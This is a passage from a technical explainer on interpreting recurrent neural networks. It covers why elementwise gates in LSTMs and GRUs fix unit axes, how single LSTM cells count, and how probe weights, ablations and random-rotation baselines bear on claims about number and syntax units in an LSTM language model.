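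Wang set the difference to 32 for the unit that learned the feature and −32 for the other seven, which no longer contribute. His formulas then give final incoming weights of length 0.18 for the successful unit and 5.66 for each of the others, so the others' activity is about 32 times larger. Their weight directions have barely changed from the initial one, which was already partly aligned with the target, so their activity still correlates with the feature. An unpenalised probe for the feature would put all its weight on the successful unit, but a probe fitted to the raw activity with a strong enough ridge penalty would rely mostly on the other seven. Ordinary random initialisation doesn't create such a sharp contrast, and Wang didn't study recurrent networks, so it is unclear how often training produces one in practice.

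## LSTM and GRU gates: why multiplying unit by unit fixes the axes

Tanh and ReLU single out the unit axes because they act on each unit separately, and gates do the same by multiplication. At each step, a gated network computes a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies each unit's stored value by the corresponding number.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is the simpler of the two common designs. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, set out both. With W for recurrent weights and U for input weights, as before, the GRU is

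z_t = σ(W_z h_{t-1} + U_z x_t + b_z)

r_t = σ(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t + b_r)

h̃_t = tanh(W_h(r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}) + U_h x_t + b_h)

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t-1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t

Here σ is the logistic function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors unit by unit. The update gate z_t sets how much of its old value each unit keeps and how much it takes from the candidate h̃_t. The reset gate r_t scales the old values before they enter the candidate.

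An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, the memory cells c_t and the hidden values h_t:

f_t = σ(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)

c̃_t = tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f_t controls what each cell keeps, the input gate i_t controls what it adds, and the output gate o_t controls what it passes to the rest of the network. A probe can use either the cell vector c_t or the hidden vector h_t, so "unit k" of an LSTM means the cell c_k together with its hidden value h_k.

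### Which changes of axes a gate allows

The derivation below does not come from a published theorem, but each step is elementary. Suppose a second LSTM stores c′ = Tc in place of c, for some fixed invertible matrix T. Multiplying by the forget gates is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix F_t with the gates on its diagonal. In the new coordinates, this matrix becomes TF_tT⁻¹. The second network also has to apply its gates unit by unit, so TF_tT⁻¹ must equal some diagonal matrix F′_t. Multiplying both sides by T gives TF_t = F′_tT, or, entry by entry,

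T_ij f_j = f′_i T_ij.

Wherever T_ij isn't zero, f′_i must equal f_j. If row i had nonzero entries in columns j and k, the old gates f_j and f_k would have to match at every step. So if every pair of units has different forget gates at some step, each row of T has only one nonzero entry. Since T is invertible, these entries lie in different columns, and T can only reorder and rescale the cells.

For example, suppose two cells have forget gates of 0.9 and 0.1. A 45-degree rotation turns the gate matrix into [[0.5, 0.4], [0.4, 0.5]]. The first new cell's update would then include 0.4 times the second new cell's previous value, which a unit-by-unit gate can't produce.

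If both gates are 0.5, the rotated matrix is still 0.5 times the identity, and the rotation does no harm. A network with one gate shared by all units therefore has no preferred axes, as long as nothing else in it is elementwise. An example is

h_t = f_t h_{t-1} + (1 − f_t)(W h_{t-1} + U x_t),

where f_t is a single number, σ(v·h_{t-1} + u·x_t). Replacing W by QWQᵀ, U by QU and v by Qv rotates the whole network and keeps its architecture. So it is the separate gate for each unit that fixes the axes, not gating as such.

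As with tanh near zero, the effect can be weak. Forget gates held at 0.99 and 0.98 give off-diagonal entries of only 0.005 after the 45-degree rotation. But over 100 steps, the first cell keeps 0.37 of its value and the second 0.13, and the off-diagonal entries grow to 0.12, about half the size of the diagonal ones.

The tanh then rules out rescaling a cell, except by flipping its sign. Suppose T multiplies a cell by α. The output gate can't compensate, because it depends on h_{t-1} and x_t but not on c_t. So tanh(αc) would have to be a fixed multiple of tanh(c), which leaves only α = 1 and α = −1, as in a plain tanh network. The tanh in a GRU's candidate has the same effect.

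In an LSTM, the gates and the candidate don't depend directly on c_{t-1}, so the term with the forget gate has to match by itself. In a GRU they all depend on h_{t-1}, so matching the equation term by term is an extra assumption. A more important limit is that the derivation covers only networks whose states are related by a matrix. It doesn't show that any two LSTMs with the same outputs must be related in this way. Albertini and Sontag prove this for tanh networks, but there seems to be no published theorem of that kind for LSTMs or GRUs. Recent work such as *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) concerns feedforward networks. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) presents software that finds the reorderings a network's code allows, and notes that other changes may also preserve the function.

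Particular weights can also restore some freedom to mix units. If two units have the same incoming gate weights and biases, their gates always have equal values, so the gates don't prevent mixing the two units.

### Flipping the sign of one LSTM unit

Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024) note in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* that reordering an LSTM's hidden units doesn't change what it computes, and they mention sign flips as another symmetry in a footnote. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) states that when units are reordered, the rows and columns of a recurrent matrix must be reordered the same way. An LSTM has four recurrent matrices, which all need the same new order.

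Sign flips take more care, because a gate has to stay positive. To make unit k store −c_k and −h_k, change the weights as follows:

| Weights | Change |
|---|---|
| Row k of W_c and U_c, and entry k of b_c | Negate |
| Column k of W_c, W_f, W_i and W_o | Negate |
| Column k of the readout V | Negate |
| Row k of U_f, U_i and U_o, and entry k of b_f, b_i and b_o | Leave alone |

The first change negates the candidate for unit k. The second cancels the new sign of h_k wherever the network feeds it back, and the third does the same at the output. If another LSTM layer follows, its input weights from unit k also change sign. The diagonal entry of W_c keeps its sign, as in a tanh network, but those of W_f, W_i and W_o change sign because unit k's gates must have the same values as before. The new cell is then f_k(−c_k) + i_k(−c̃_k), the negative of the old one, and because tanh is odd, h_k changes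 sign too.

Yeh, Hu and Schwing (2019), in *Chirality Nets for Human Pose Regression*, faced the same requirement when designing an LSTM whose output would mirror correctly when its input, a human pose, was mirrored left to right. Making every matrix respect the reflection failed, because if a gate and a cell both change sign, their product doesn't. They had to make the gates unaffected by negation and let only the cell values change sign.

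As in a tanh network, the sign of a single probe weight is therefore arbitrary. But c_k and h_k always flip together, so if probes for the same property have weights of opposite sign on c_k and h_k, that difference is meaningful. Gate values don't flip, so this symmetry doesn't change the signs of the weights in a probe trained on the forget gates.

### Where the memory sits

A vanilla tanh network has fixed unit axes even without gates, but it carries a value forward in time differently from an LSTM.

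An LSTM cell's new value includes its own old value, multiplied by its own forget gate. Other units can affect it only through the gates and the candidate. If f_k stays at 1 and i_k at 0 for 50 steps, c_k does not change, whatever the other cells do. In a vanilla tanh network, the old state reaches the new one only through W, so a long memory near rest needs a slowly decaying mode of W, which can spread over many units. Coordinates computed from W, like those in which Dräger deleted couplings, are therefore a more natural place to look for this network's memory than its single units.

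Can and colleagues' formula for the GRU has separate terms for the two paths. The matrix of derivatives of h_t with respect to h_{t-1} is a sum whose first term is the diagonal matrix of update gates. The other terms all contain recurrent weights, and they approach zero as the update gates approach 1.

They also worked out the eigenvalues of this matrix for large, randomly initialised GRUs resting at zero, with every update gate at z and every reset gate at r. The eigenvalues fill a disc in the complex plane centred at z with radius (1 − z)ra, where a measures the size of the recurrent weights in the candidate. With z = 0.9, r = 0.5 and a = 1, every eigenvalue lies within 0.05 of 0.9, so every unit keeps roughly nine-tenths of its value per step. With z = 0 and r = 1, the GRU becomes a plain tanh network. If a stays at 1, the disc is then centred at zero with radius 1, and only a few modes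 decay slowly.

In that resting state all the update gates are equal, so they slow forgetting but don't favour the unit axes. The gates have to differ between units to favour those axes. Even then, a cell that holds its value makes single-unit storage easy, but training may not use it.

### A counter in a single cell

Training can lead an LSTM to count with a single cell. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, asked what recurrent networks can do with finite precision and one step of computation per input symbol, and showed how one LSTM cell can work as a counter. To count, the network sets the forget gate f and the input gate i to 1 and the candidate to 1 or −1, so the cell goes up or down by one. To leave the count alone, it sets f to 1 and i to 0, and to reset it, it sets both to 0. These are extreme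 values of σ and tanh, so large weights produce them easily and keep them stable.

One counter is enough to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, written aⁿbⁿ. The cell adds one for each a, subtracts one for each b, and should end at zero. The network must also reject an a that comes after a b. Two counters are enough for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, one comparing a's with b's and the other comparing b's with c's.

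The other designs have more trouble counting. A tanh unit stays between −1 and 1, so it can count only in small steps over a limited range. A GRU unit is a weighted average of its old value and a tanh, which confines it to the same range, and counting there requires precise gate values between 0 and 1. An LSTM whose input gate is tied to its forget gate, with i = 1 − f, also computes a weighted average, so it loses the ability to count without limit. ReLU networks can count without limit, but they need two units per counter, one for increases and one for decreases. A probe for the count would need equal and opposite weights on the two units.

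Weiss and colleagues trained 10-unit LSTMs and GRUs on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100 and on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with n up to 50. They then tested the networks on longer strings and on 1,000 random strings per language with equal or nearly equal numbers of each letter.

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ: first errors | After n = 256 | Also accepts one extra b when n > 38 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ: first errors | After n = 100 | Already accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's |
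| aⁿbⁿ: accuracy on random strings | 100% | 87.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ: accuracy on random strings | 98.6% | 86.9% |

Plots of the cells in the LSTM for aⁿbⁿ clearly show counting on a string of 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, although the network gets this string wrong. The LSTM for aⁿbⁿcⁿ has two cells that count. In the GRU for aⁿbⁿ, some units may be counting over a limited range, but they behave erratically on long strings. The GRU for aⁿbⁿcⁿ is even harder to interpret.

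The LSTM's errors come from gates that aren't quite saturated. If a cell goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b, it ends at 1 instead of 0 after 100 a's and 100 b's, and one more b brings it back to about 0. This fits what Weiss and colleagues observed past n = 256, where the LSTM rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted strings with one extra b.

The extent of the theoretical difference between LSTMs and GRUs depends on what finite precision means. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision GRUs are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which agrees with Weiss and colleagues. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) also describes GRUs as lacking the LSTM's counting behaviour. But *On the Computational Power of RNNs* proves the same limit for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which Weiss and colleagues say can count. The results probably disagree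 because a fixed number of bits can represent only finitely many values, so strictly speaking every counter has a limit, including an LSTM's.

A probe for the running count could put all its weight on a counter cell, which would make the weight easy to interpret. Whether the cell counts a's upward or downward is arbitrary, by the sign symmetry. It matters a good deal whether the probe reads the cell or the hidden vector h, because only the cell keeps the actual number. Since tanh(3) is already 0.995, counts of 10 and 100 give practically the same hidden value when the output gate is open, and a probe on h can recover little more than whether the count is positive, negative or near zero. Cells also have no upper limit, so standardised weights are the safer guide. Weiss and colleagues did not train probes or ablate the counters. Their evidence that the network uses these cells is the match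 between the cells' values and the network's errors, which is fairly persuasive for a network of 10 units.

### Position stored as magnitude

Weiss and colleagues mention that a GRU could keep a rough count by dividing a unit's value by a fixed number at every symbol, so that the remaining size records how many symbols have passed. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, small GRUs using size in a similar way to record the order of a sequence.

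The GRUs read up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, then a marker, and then had to repeat the tokens. While repeating them, the network received its previous output as the next input. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units all learned the task well.

Csordás and colleagues first expected each position to have its own subspace, a set of directions in the final hidden state that stores that position's token. They learned a rotation of the state, assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position, and replaced the coordinates for some positions with those from another sequence. If the subspaces exist, the network should then output the edited sequence. They then repeated the test with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

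Neither worked on the smallest networks, so they tested a third idea, that a token has the same direction wherever it occurs and its position sets its magnitude. To change the token at position j, they added to the state the vector

s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old), with s_j = gγʲ + βj + b,

where e_new and e_old are learned vectors for the two tokens, and g, γ, β and b are learned scales with one entry per unit. The table gives the share of sequences that came out right after each edit. The last row is for a linear probe that predicts all the tokens at once from the final state.

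| Number of units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy, no edit | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled token vectors | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

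Csordás and colleagues call the small networks' code an onion, because the decoder has to peel it layer by layer. Suppose a single unit stores one token as +1 and another as −1, and each position counts 0.4 times as much as the one before, the ratio they used in a toy model. The sequence +, −, − gives 1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44. This is positive, so the first token is +. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second is −. Adding back 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is −. This always works, because the tokens after any position add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 0.67 times that position's contribution, which is too little to change the sign.

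A linear probe on this unit can only set a threshold. The eight sequences of three tokens have the values 1.56, 1.24, 0.76, 0.44 and their negatives. From the highest value to the lowest, the third token alternates between + and −, so the best threshold for it is right for only five of the eight sequences. The best threshold for the second token is right for six, and the best for the first token is right for all eight. The best probes for all three positions give the unit a weight of the same sign, and one cannot tell from those weights that magnitude separates the positions.

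Although a 64-unit GRU has more capacity, a linear probe still fails almost completely on it. The state does contain the sequence, since a probe that predicts one token at a time, subtracting each from the state before predicting the next, gets 97% of sequences right. An ordinary nonlinear probe gets only 4%, so nonlinearity alone isn't enough. The code also depends on whether the network receives its own outputs while repeating the sequence. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs without this feedback, a linear probe got 89% right. A network that lacks the feedback has no easy way to learn which token to subtract next.

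The scaled edit also works on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success is weaker evidence for an onion code in the small networks than it looks. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate the large networks' gates because it gives each unit its own decay rate. The case for the onion code in the small networks therefore depends as much on the failure of the alternatives as on the edit.

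The gates also behave differently in the two kinds of network. In the 1,024-unit GRU, different units' update gates close sharply at different positions (a closed gate keeps the old value, so z is near 1 in the equations above). A unit whose gate closes just after position 3 retains what it took in at position 3. Csordás and colleagues describe the resulting subspaces as aligned with the unit axes, although they based this on the gates and did not repeat the edits without a rotation. In the 64-unit GRU, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new token enters at a smaller scale than the last.

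This is what the derivation above would suggest. Rotating the units would badly disrupt gates that close at different times, because their values are very unequal, whereas gates that close together act almost like one shared gate and barely restrict the axes. So the large GRU's update gates give a good reason to expect unit-aligned storage, and the small one's give hardly any, although the two have the same architecture. Plotting the gates is an easy check before interpreting a large probe weight.

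*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the onion code as a counterexample to the strong form of that hypothesis, which holds that networks encode every concept as a direction. Csordás and colleagues are more cautious about its scope. The code suits reading a sequence back in order but not looking up arbitrary positions, and they say it is unclear whether it is useful in more realistic tasks.

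Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, tested the onion account on English words. Their network, an LSTM encoder and decoder with 128 units each, repeats words given as sequences of speech sounds. They measured how much each sound changed the encoder's cell and hidden values. The change got smaller at later positions, as the onion account predicts, but its direction did not stay fixed. The same sound changed the values in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones.

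Momeni and colleagues therefore tried an edit in which each unit's scale oscillates with position as it decays. This edit succeeded in 72% of attempts to turn a real word into a made-up one, compared with 63% for the onion edit. Replacing a single position's subspace never succeeded. If the scales do oscillate this way, one unit can push toward a sound at position 2 and away from the same sound at position 5, and probes for the two positions could give that unit weights of opposite sign. Momeni and colleagues studied only one trained network, and because size mattered so much in the GRUs, they think the pattern probably does not hold in every network.

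## Syntax units in an LSTM language model: from probe weight to ablation

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) is probably the fullest study of unit-level probe weights in a recurrent language model. It examines the same two-layer LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues had probed, which was trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. Units 1 to 650 are in the first layer and units 651 to 1,300 in the second. The model dates from 2018, and transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most language modelling, but few networks have had their single units studied so closely.

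Lakretz and colleagues used ablation, without a probe, to find two units that store grammatical number. They used probe weights only to find a separate group of units that track syntax.

### Number units, found by ablation

The correct verb form after "the boy near the cars" is "greets" rather than "greet". Lakretz and colleagues generated sentences with several such structures, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and counted the model as correct if it gave the right verb form the higher probability. They then ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn by fixing its activation at zero. Only ablating unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the harder sentences.

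| Sentences | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets …" | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| "The boys near the car greet …" | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| "The boy near the cars greets …" | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| Sentences from a natural corpus | 93.9% | 75.3% | Little change |

"Little change" means a fall of less than 10%. Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural and unit 988 only when it is singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit.

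The gates help explain this asymmetry. The singular unit's input gate opens wide only for a singular subject, and the cell then stores a negative value until the verb. After a plural subject, the cell presumably stays near zero. Fixing the unit at zero therefore changes little after a plural subject, but after a singular one it replaces the stored value with one typical of a plural.

Ablating units one at a time, like reading probe weights, relies on the assumption that the unit axes are meaningful. In an LSTM, the gates justify this assumption. The ablation result is also good evidence that number is aligned with individual units over long distances, because if a hundred units had shared it, ablating any one of them would probably have had little effect.

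### Syntax units, found by probe weights

The number units have to hold their values until the verb arrives, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for other units that might control when they do this. They used syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word, as a stand-in for sentence structure. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are".

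Syntactic depth tends to increase with a word's position, so a unit that only counted words could be mistaken for a syntax unit. To prevent this, Lakretz and colleagues sampled evenly from all combinations of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8, which gave 4,033 positions from 1,303 sentences. They fitted a ridge probe to all the units' hidden states, with word frequency as an extra input. The probe explained 85% of the variance in depth on held-out data.

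That figure describes the whole hidden state and would be the same after any rotation, so it isn't evidence for syntax units. Such evidence has to come from the weights, which had a mean of 0.00076 and a standard deviation of 0.0786. Lakretz and colleagues selected the units whose weights were more than three standard deviations from the mean, or beyond about 0.24 in magnitude. They call these units a small subset but don't say how many there were.

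### What a random rotation would give

Lakretz and colleagues did not compare their weights with the weights on rotated axes. The weights of a ridge probe on raw states rotate with the states, so an analyst can make this comparison by rotating the weight vector instead of refitting the probe. A random rotation turns any weight vector w, however concentrated, into a vector of the same length in a random direction. With n units, the new weights are roughly Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation |w|/√n.

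A Gaussian variable falls more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time. After a random rotation, an average of 0.0027 × 650 = 1.8 coordinates would pass the cutoff in a single layer, or 3.5 in both layers, so the cutoff will usually produce a few "syntax units" even on arbitrary axes. Eight or more of the 1,300 coordinates would pass in only about 3% of rotations. Finding four such units would therefore be no evidence that depth is aligned with units, but finding 20 would be fairly strong evidence.

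The largest weight can be more informative than the number of large weights. Among 1,300 random coordinates, the largest is typically about 3.5 standard deviations from zero, and fewer than one rotation in a thousand produces a coordinate beyond five standard deviations. Lakretz and colleagues report that unit 1150, the syntax unit they examined most closely, had one of the highest weights, but they do not give its value. A weight just past the cutoff accounts for only 9/1,300, or 0.7%, of the sum of squared weights.

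All the units that Lakretz and colleagues identified were in the second layer. This could still happen by chance, because the layers are separate vectors and may differ in how much they encode about depth. A fairer baseline therefore rotates each layer separately, rather than mixing all 1,300 coordinates, which would put about half the large weights in each layer. If the second layer has nearly all the weight, its weights have a standard deviation √2 times that of the full set, so a cutoff of three standard deviations for the full set is only 2.1 of that layer's standard deviations. About 22 units would pass it by chance.

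*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* compares the units of 12 language models, three of them Mamba models, with a random-rotation baseline. The researchers matched each unit of one model with the best-correlated unit of another and measured the correlation on new sentences. The average was 0.27 for the stored units and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the correlation fell in all 12 pairs of models. They found the same decline when they matched units to linguistic features, including grammaticality. The stored axes still did worse than the best rotation they could find, so a real preference for the unit axes can be small.

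### Measuring concentration with the participation ratio

The participation ratio measures how concentrated a weight vector is without requiring a cutoff:

PR = (Σw_i²)² / Σw_i⁴.

It is 1 if one unit has all the weight and k if k units have weights of equal magnitude and the rest have none. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024) uses it to count the neurons that contribute to the direction in which a small disturbance grows fastest.

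For a random direction, the weights w_i are approximately Gaussian with mean zero, so if w_i² averages σ², w_i⁴ averages about 3σ⁴. The ratio is then about (nσ²)²/(3nσ⁴) = n/3, or 217 for 650 units and 433 for 1,300. Someone who took n as the baseline would therefore mistake a random direction for a concentrated one. Across rotations of 1,300 units, the ratio's standard deviation is only about 20, so even moderate concentration is easy to detect.

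Here are some examples with 1,300 units:

| Weights | Units beyond three standard deviations | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All on one unit | 1 | 1 |
| Equal on 100 units, zero elsewhere | 100 | 100 |
| Equal on 200 units, zero elsewhere | 0 | 200 |
| One unit with 10% of the squared length, the rest random | About 3 | 84 |
| Random direction | About 3.5 | 433 |

If 200 units share the weight equally, the vector is much more concentrated than a random direction, but no unit passes the cutoff. Giving one unit a tenth of the squared length hardly changes the number of large weights but reduces the participation ratio from 433 to 84. In that case, one unit stands out and the remaining weight is as spread out as it would be by chance, so the ratio doesn't mean that 84 units carry the feature. It helps to plot the sorted weights as well.

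If a ridge probe's participation ratio is far below its values after random rotations, the unit axes are special in some way, but the feature need not be aligned with particular units. Unequal unit scales can also lower the ratio if the analyst hasn't standardised the units, and so can units that only cancel noise. Redundant units raise it. A low ratio also doesn't show that the network uses the units with large weights.

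Physicists often use the reciprocal of the participation ratio, called the inverse participation ratio, which *Spectra of Sparse Random Matrices* (2008) defines as Σv_i⁴/(Σv_i²)². Others use "participation ratio" for a measure of dimensionality, as in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025), which computes it from the eigenvalues of the hidden states' covariance matrix. Rotating the states leaves those eigenvalues unchanged, so this measure can't show whether anything lines up with units.

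### Ablating the syntax units

Lakretz and colleagues warn that correlations among units may affect the interpretation of regression weights. They therefore also ablated all the syntax units together and compared the loss in agreement performance with the loss from ablating each of 1,000 random sets of the same size.

| Sentences | p-value |
|---|---|
| "The boy near the cars greets …" | Below 0.001 |
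| The same with an adverb before the verb | 0.011 |
| Sentences from a natural corpus | 0.024 |
| "The boys near the car greet …" with an adverb before the verb | 0.034 |
| "The boys near the car greet …" | 0.052 |

A p-value of 0.024 means that roughly 24 of the 1,000 random sets did at least as much damage. With five tests, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.01, and only one test meets that threshold. But all five effects are in the same direction, so the group probably matters for agreement.

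The probe predicted depth but the ablation measured agreement, so units with large weights for depth could affect agreement for some other reason, such as encoding a different property that correlates with depth. If Lakretz and colleagues drew the random sets from both layers, some of the difference could also come from the syntax units' position in the second layer, next to the output.

Studies of newer language models show why ablation results need to be compared with a random control. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that ablating the 0.5% of units most responsive to syntax reduced performance on grammar tests by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units ablated, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so most of the damage no longer depended on which units the researchers chose. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language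 Models* (2026), ablating selected hidden-state units reduced accuracy by almost the same amount as ablating random ones.

### How unit 1150 connects to the number units

The cell value of syntax unit 1150 rose from the subject to the verb and dropped sharply right after the verb. Lakretz and colleagues saw the same pattern when another verb, or even two nouns and two verbs, came between the subject and its verb. The other syntax units showed no easily interpretable pattern and no clear links to the number units.

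Lakretz and colleagues then examined the recurrent weights that feed the number units' gates, multiplying each weight by the sending unit's maximal activity on the test sentences. The scaling did not change their conclusions. It serves the same purpose as standardising a probe weight, but it relies on a single extreme value rather than all the data, which a standard deviation uses.

The connections from unit 1150 stood out from the other incoming connections by the following numbers of standard deviations:

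| Connection from unit 1150 to | Plural unit 776 | Singular unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the number units' forget gates toward 1, which preserves their values, and their input gates toward 0, which keeps later nouns from overwriting those values. When it turns negative at the end of the dependency, it has the opposite effect. A sign flip would reverse the sign of the unit's probe weight but leave its effect on the gates unchanged.

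These connections are much stronger evidence than a probe weight just past three standard deviations. Each number unit receives 650 recurrent connections to each gate from its own layer. If those weights average about zero and the standard deviation was calculated over all of them, a connection at 16.2 standard deviations accounts for 16.2²/650, or 40%, of their summed squares. The weakest of the four connections accounts for 8%.

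Lakretz and colleagues ablated 1,300 units one at a time, including unit 1150, and only ablations of the two number units consistently reduced accuracy to chance. Presumably other units can compensate for the loss of unit 1150, or the gates work reasonably well without it. It is probably an important part of the mechanism, but the model depends on it less than on the number units.

### When the network encodes number without relying on it

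Ablating single units did not impair agreement in easy sentences such as "the boy greets", so Lakretz and colleagues looked for number information outside the two number units. They trained a linear probe on the remaining cells as the model read the subject, then tested it on later words. In the sentences they used, a second noun had the opposite number from the subject.

The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random plural example a higher score than a random singular one. The probe did well for several words, but its AUC fell to zero around the second noun. Chance is 0.5, so an AUC of zero means the probe was consistently wrong about the subject's number. This happened because these units had switched to the number of the latest noun. Probes on the number units kept predicting the subject's number correctly.

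Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Ablating them reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of the same size (p < 0.01). The model therefore uses this distributed code when the verb comes soon after the subject. A number probe trained only on these sentences could give large weights to units that are useless for long-distance agreement.

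Giulianelli and colleagues had concluded, without examining single units, that the model represents number in at least two ways, one around the subject and another that lasts longer. They trained a separate probe at each word from the subject to the verb and tested every probe at every other position. The probe trained at the subject transferred poorly to later words, but probes trained between the subject and the verb transferred well to one another. When they used probes to adjust the model's states just after the subject, agreement accuracy improved considerably, so the probes' directions affect the model's predictions.

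Antverg and Belinkov's objection that a network need not use the information it encodes applies to the syntax probe. An R² of 0.85 shows that the hidden states encode depth, but the model might predict verbs without using it. Ablation only partly addresses this objection. In multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov could set 200 to 400 of a layer's 768 units to zero, depending on the layer, without changing the output in most cases. When they zeroed 50 units related to grammatical gender in Spanish, only 1% of predictions were wrong. When they shifted the same units toward their average values for the other gender, 49% of predictions were wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. A weak effect from zeroing units is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use them.

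A strong effect can also be misleading. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained LSTMs, GRUs, Mamba models and transformers on tasks such as tracking the nesting depth of brackets. Removing the probe's direction from the hidden states lowered the networks' accuracy on the bracket task by close to a third, but a new probe trained on the altered states could still predict the depth just as well.

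Jiang explains that networks can encode a variable more than once. If two coordinates both hold y and the probe reads only the first, removing that coordinate disables the probe while y remains in the second. If the network, like the probe, reads only the first coordinate, its performance collapses even though y is still available. If it reads only the second, its performance doesn't change. In either case, the ablation doesn't show whether the network needs y.

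Lakretz and colleagues do not report fitting a new depth probe after ablating the syntax units. Their ablation shows that the model relies on those units for agreement, but it does not show that the model loses information about depth without them.

Jiang's remedy is to keep removing probe directions until no linear probe does better than chance, then compare the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same dimension. In two pretrained models, this reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for the random subspaces. The method is a better test of whether a network uses a variable, but it doesn't show which units store the variable, because the directions it removes can involve every unit.

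### Twenty Italian models

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) looked for number units in 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked each model's units by how much damage ablating each one alone caused, then ablated the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

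When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, every model's accuracy dropped to chance after it lost fewer than four of its 1,300 units. Ablating more units brought accuracy below chance, because the models then defaulted to the singular. In 19 of the 20 models, the top unit's gates behaved much as in the English model. Seven models used one unit for both numbers, with opposite signs for singular and plural, instead of a unit specialised in one number. Ablating three units brought gender agreement close to chance, so the models also concentrated grammatical gender in a few units.

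The 2020 study also tested a prediction based on the model having so few number units. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the model has to store the number of "boy" and the number of "farmer" at the same time. If one small group of units can hold only one number at a time, the model should fail on "watches". As predicted, its accuracy on such inner verbs fell below chance, while human readers stayed above it. This is much better evidence that the network uses these units than a large probe weight would be.

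The researchers didn't look for syntax units in the Italian models because they lacked the necessary resources. A footnote in the 2019 paper says its key findings also held for other random initializations and training settings, but doesn't say which ones. The evidence for recurrence across models is therefore much stronger for number units than for syntax units, which were the only units found through probe weights.

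### Unit-level studies from 2025 and 2026

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites the 2019 paper as an example of analyzing individual neurons. It warns that such analysis won't reveal much if a network stores information in subspaces that aren't aligned with the unit axes. However, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban stores much of its information along those axes.

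In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The network is a convolutional LSTM, which applies the same weights at every square. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel has one value per square, so a channel corresponds to a unit copied across the grid. Earlier researchers had used linear probes to find the network's planned moves. Taufeeque and colleagues instead inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that represent planned paths. A high value at a square in one of these channels usually means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction.

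To test these labels, they erased what a channel had carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channel's value from the previous observation. This disrupts the network less than fixing a unit at zero throughout, because it removes only long-term memory. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To control for group size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the rate by 41.3%.

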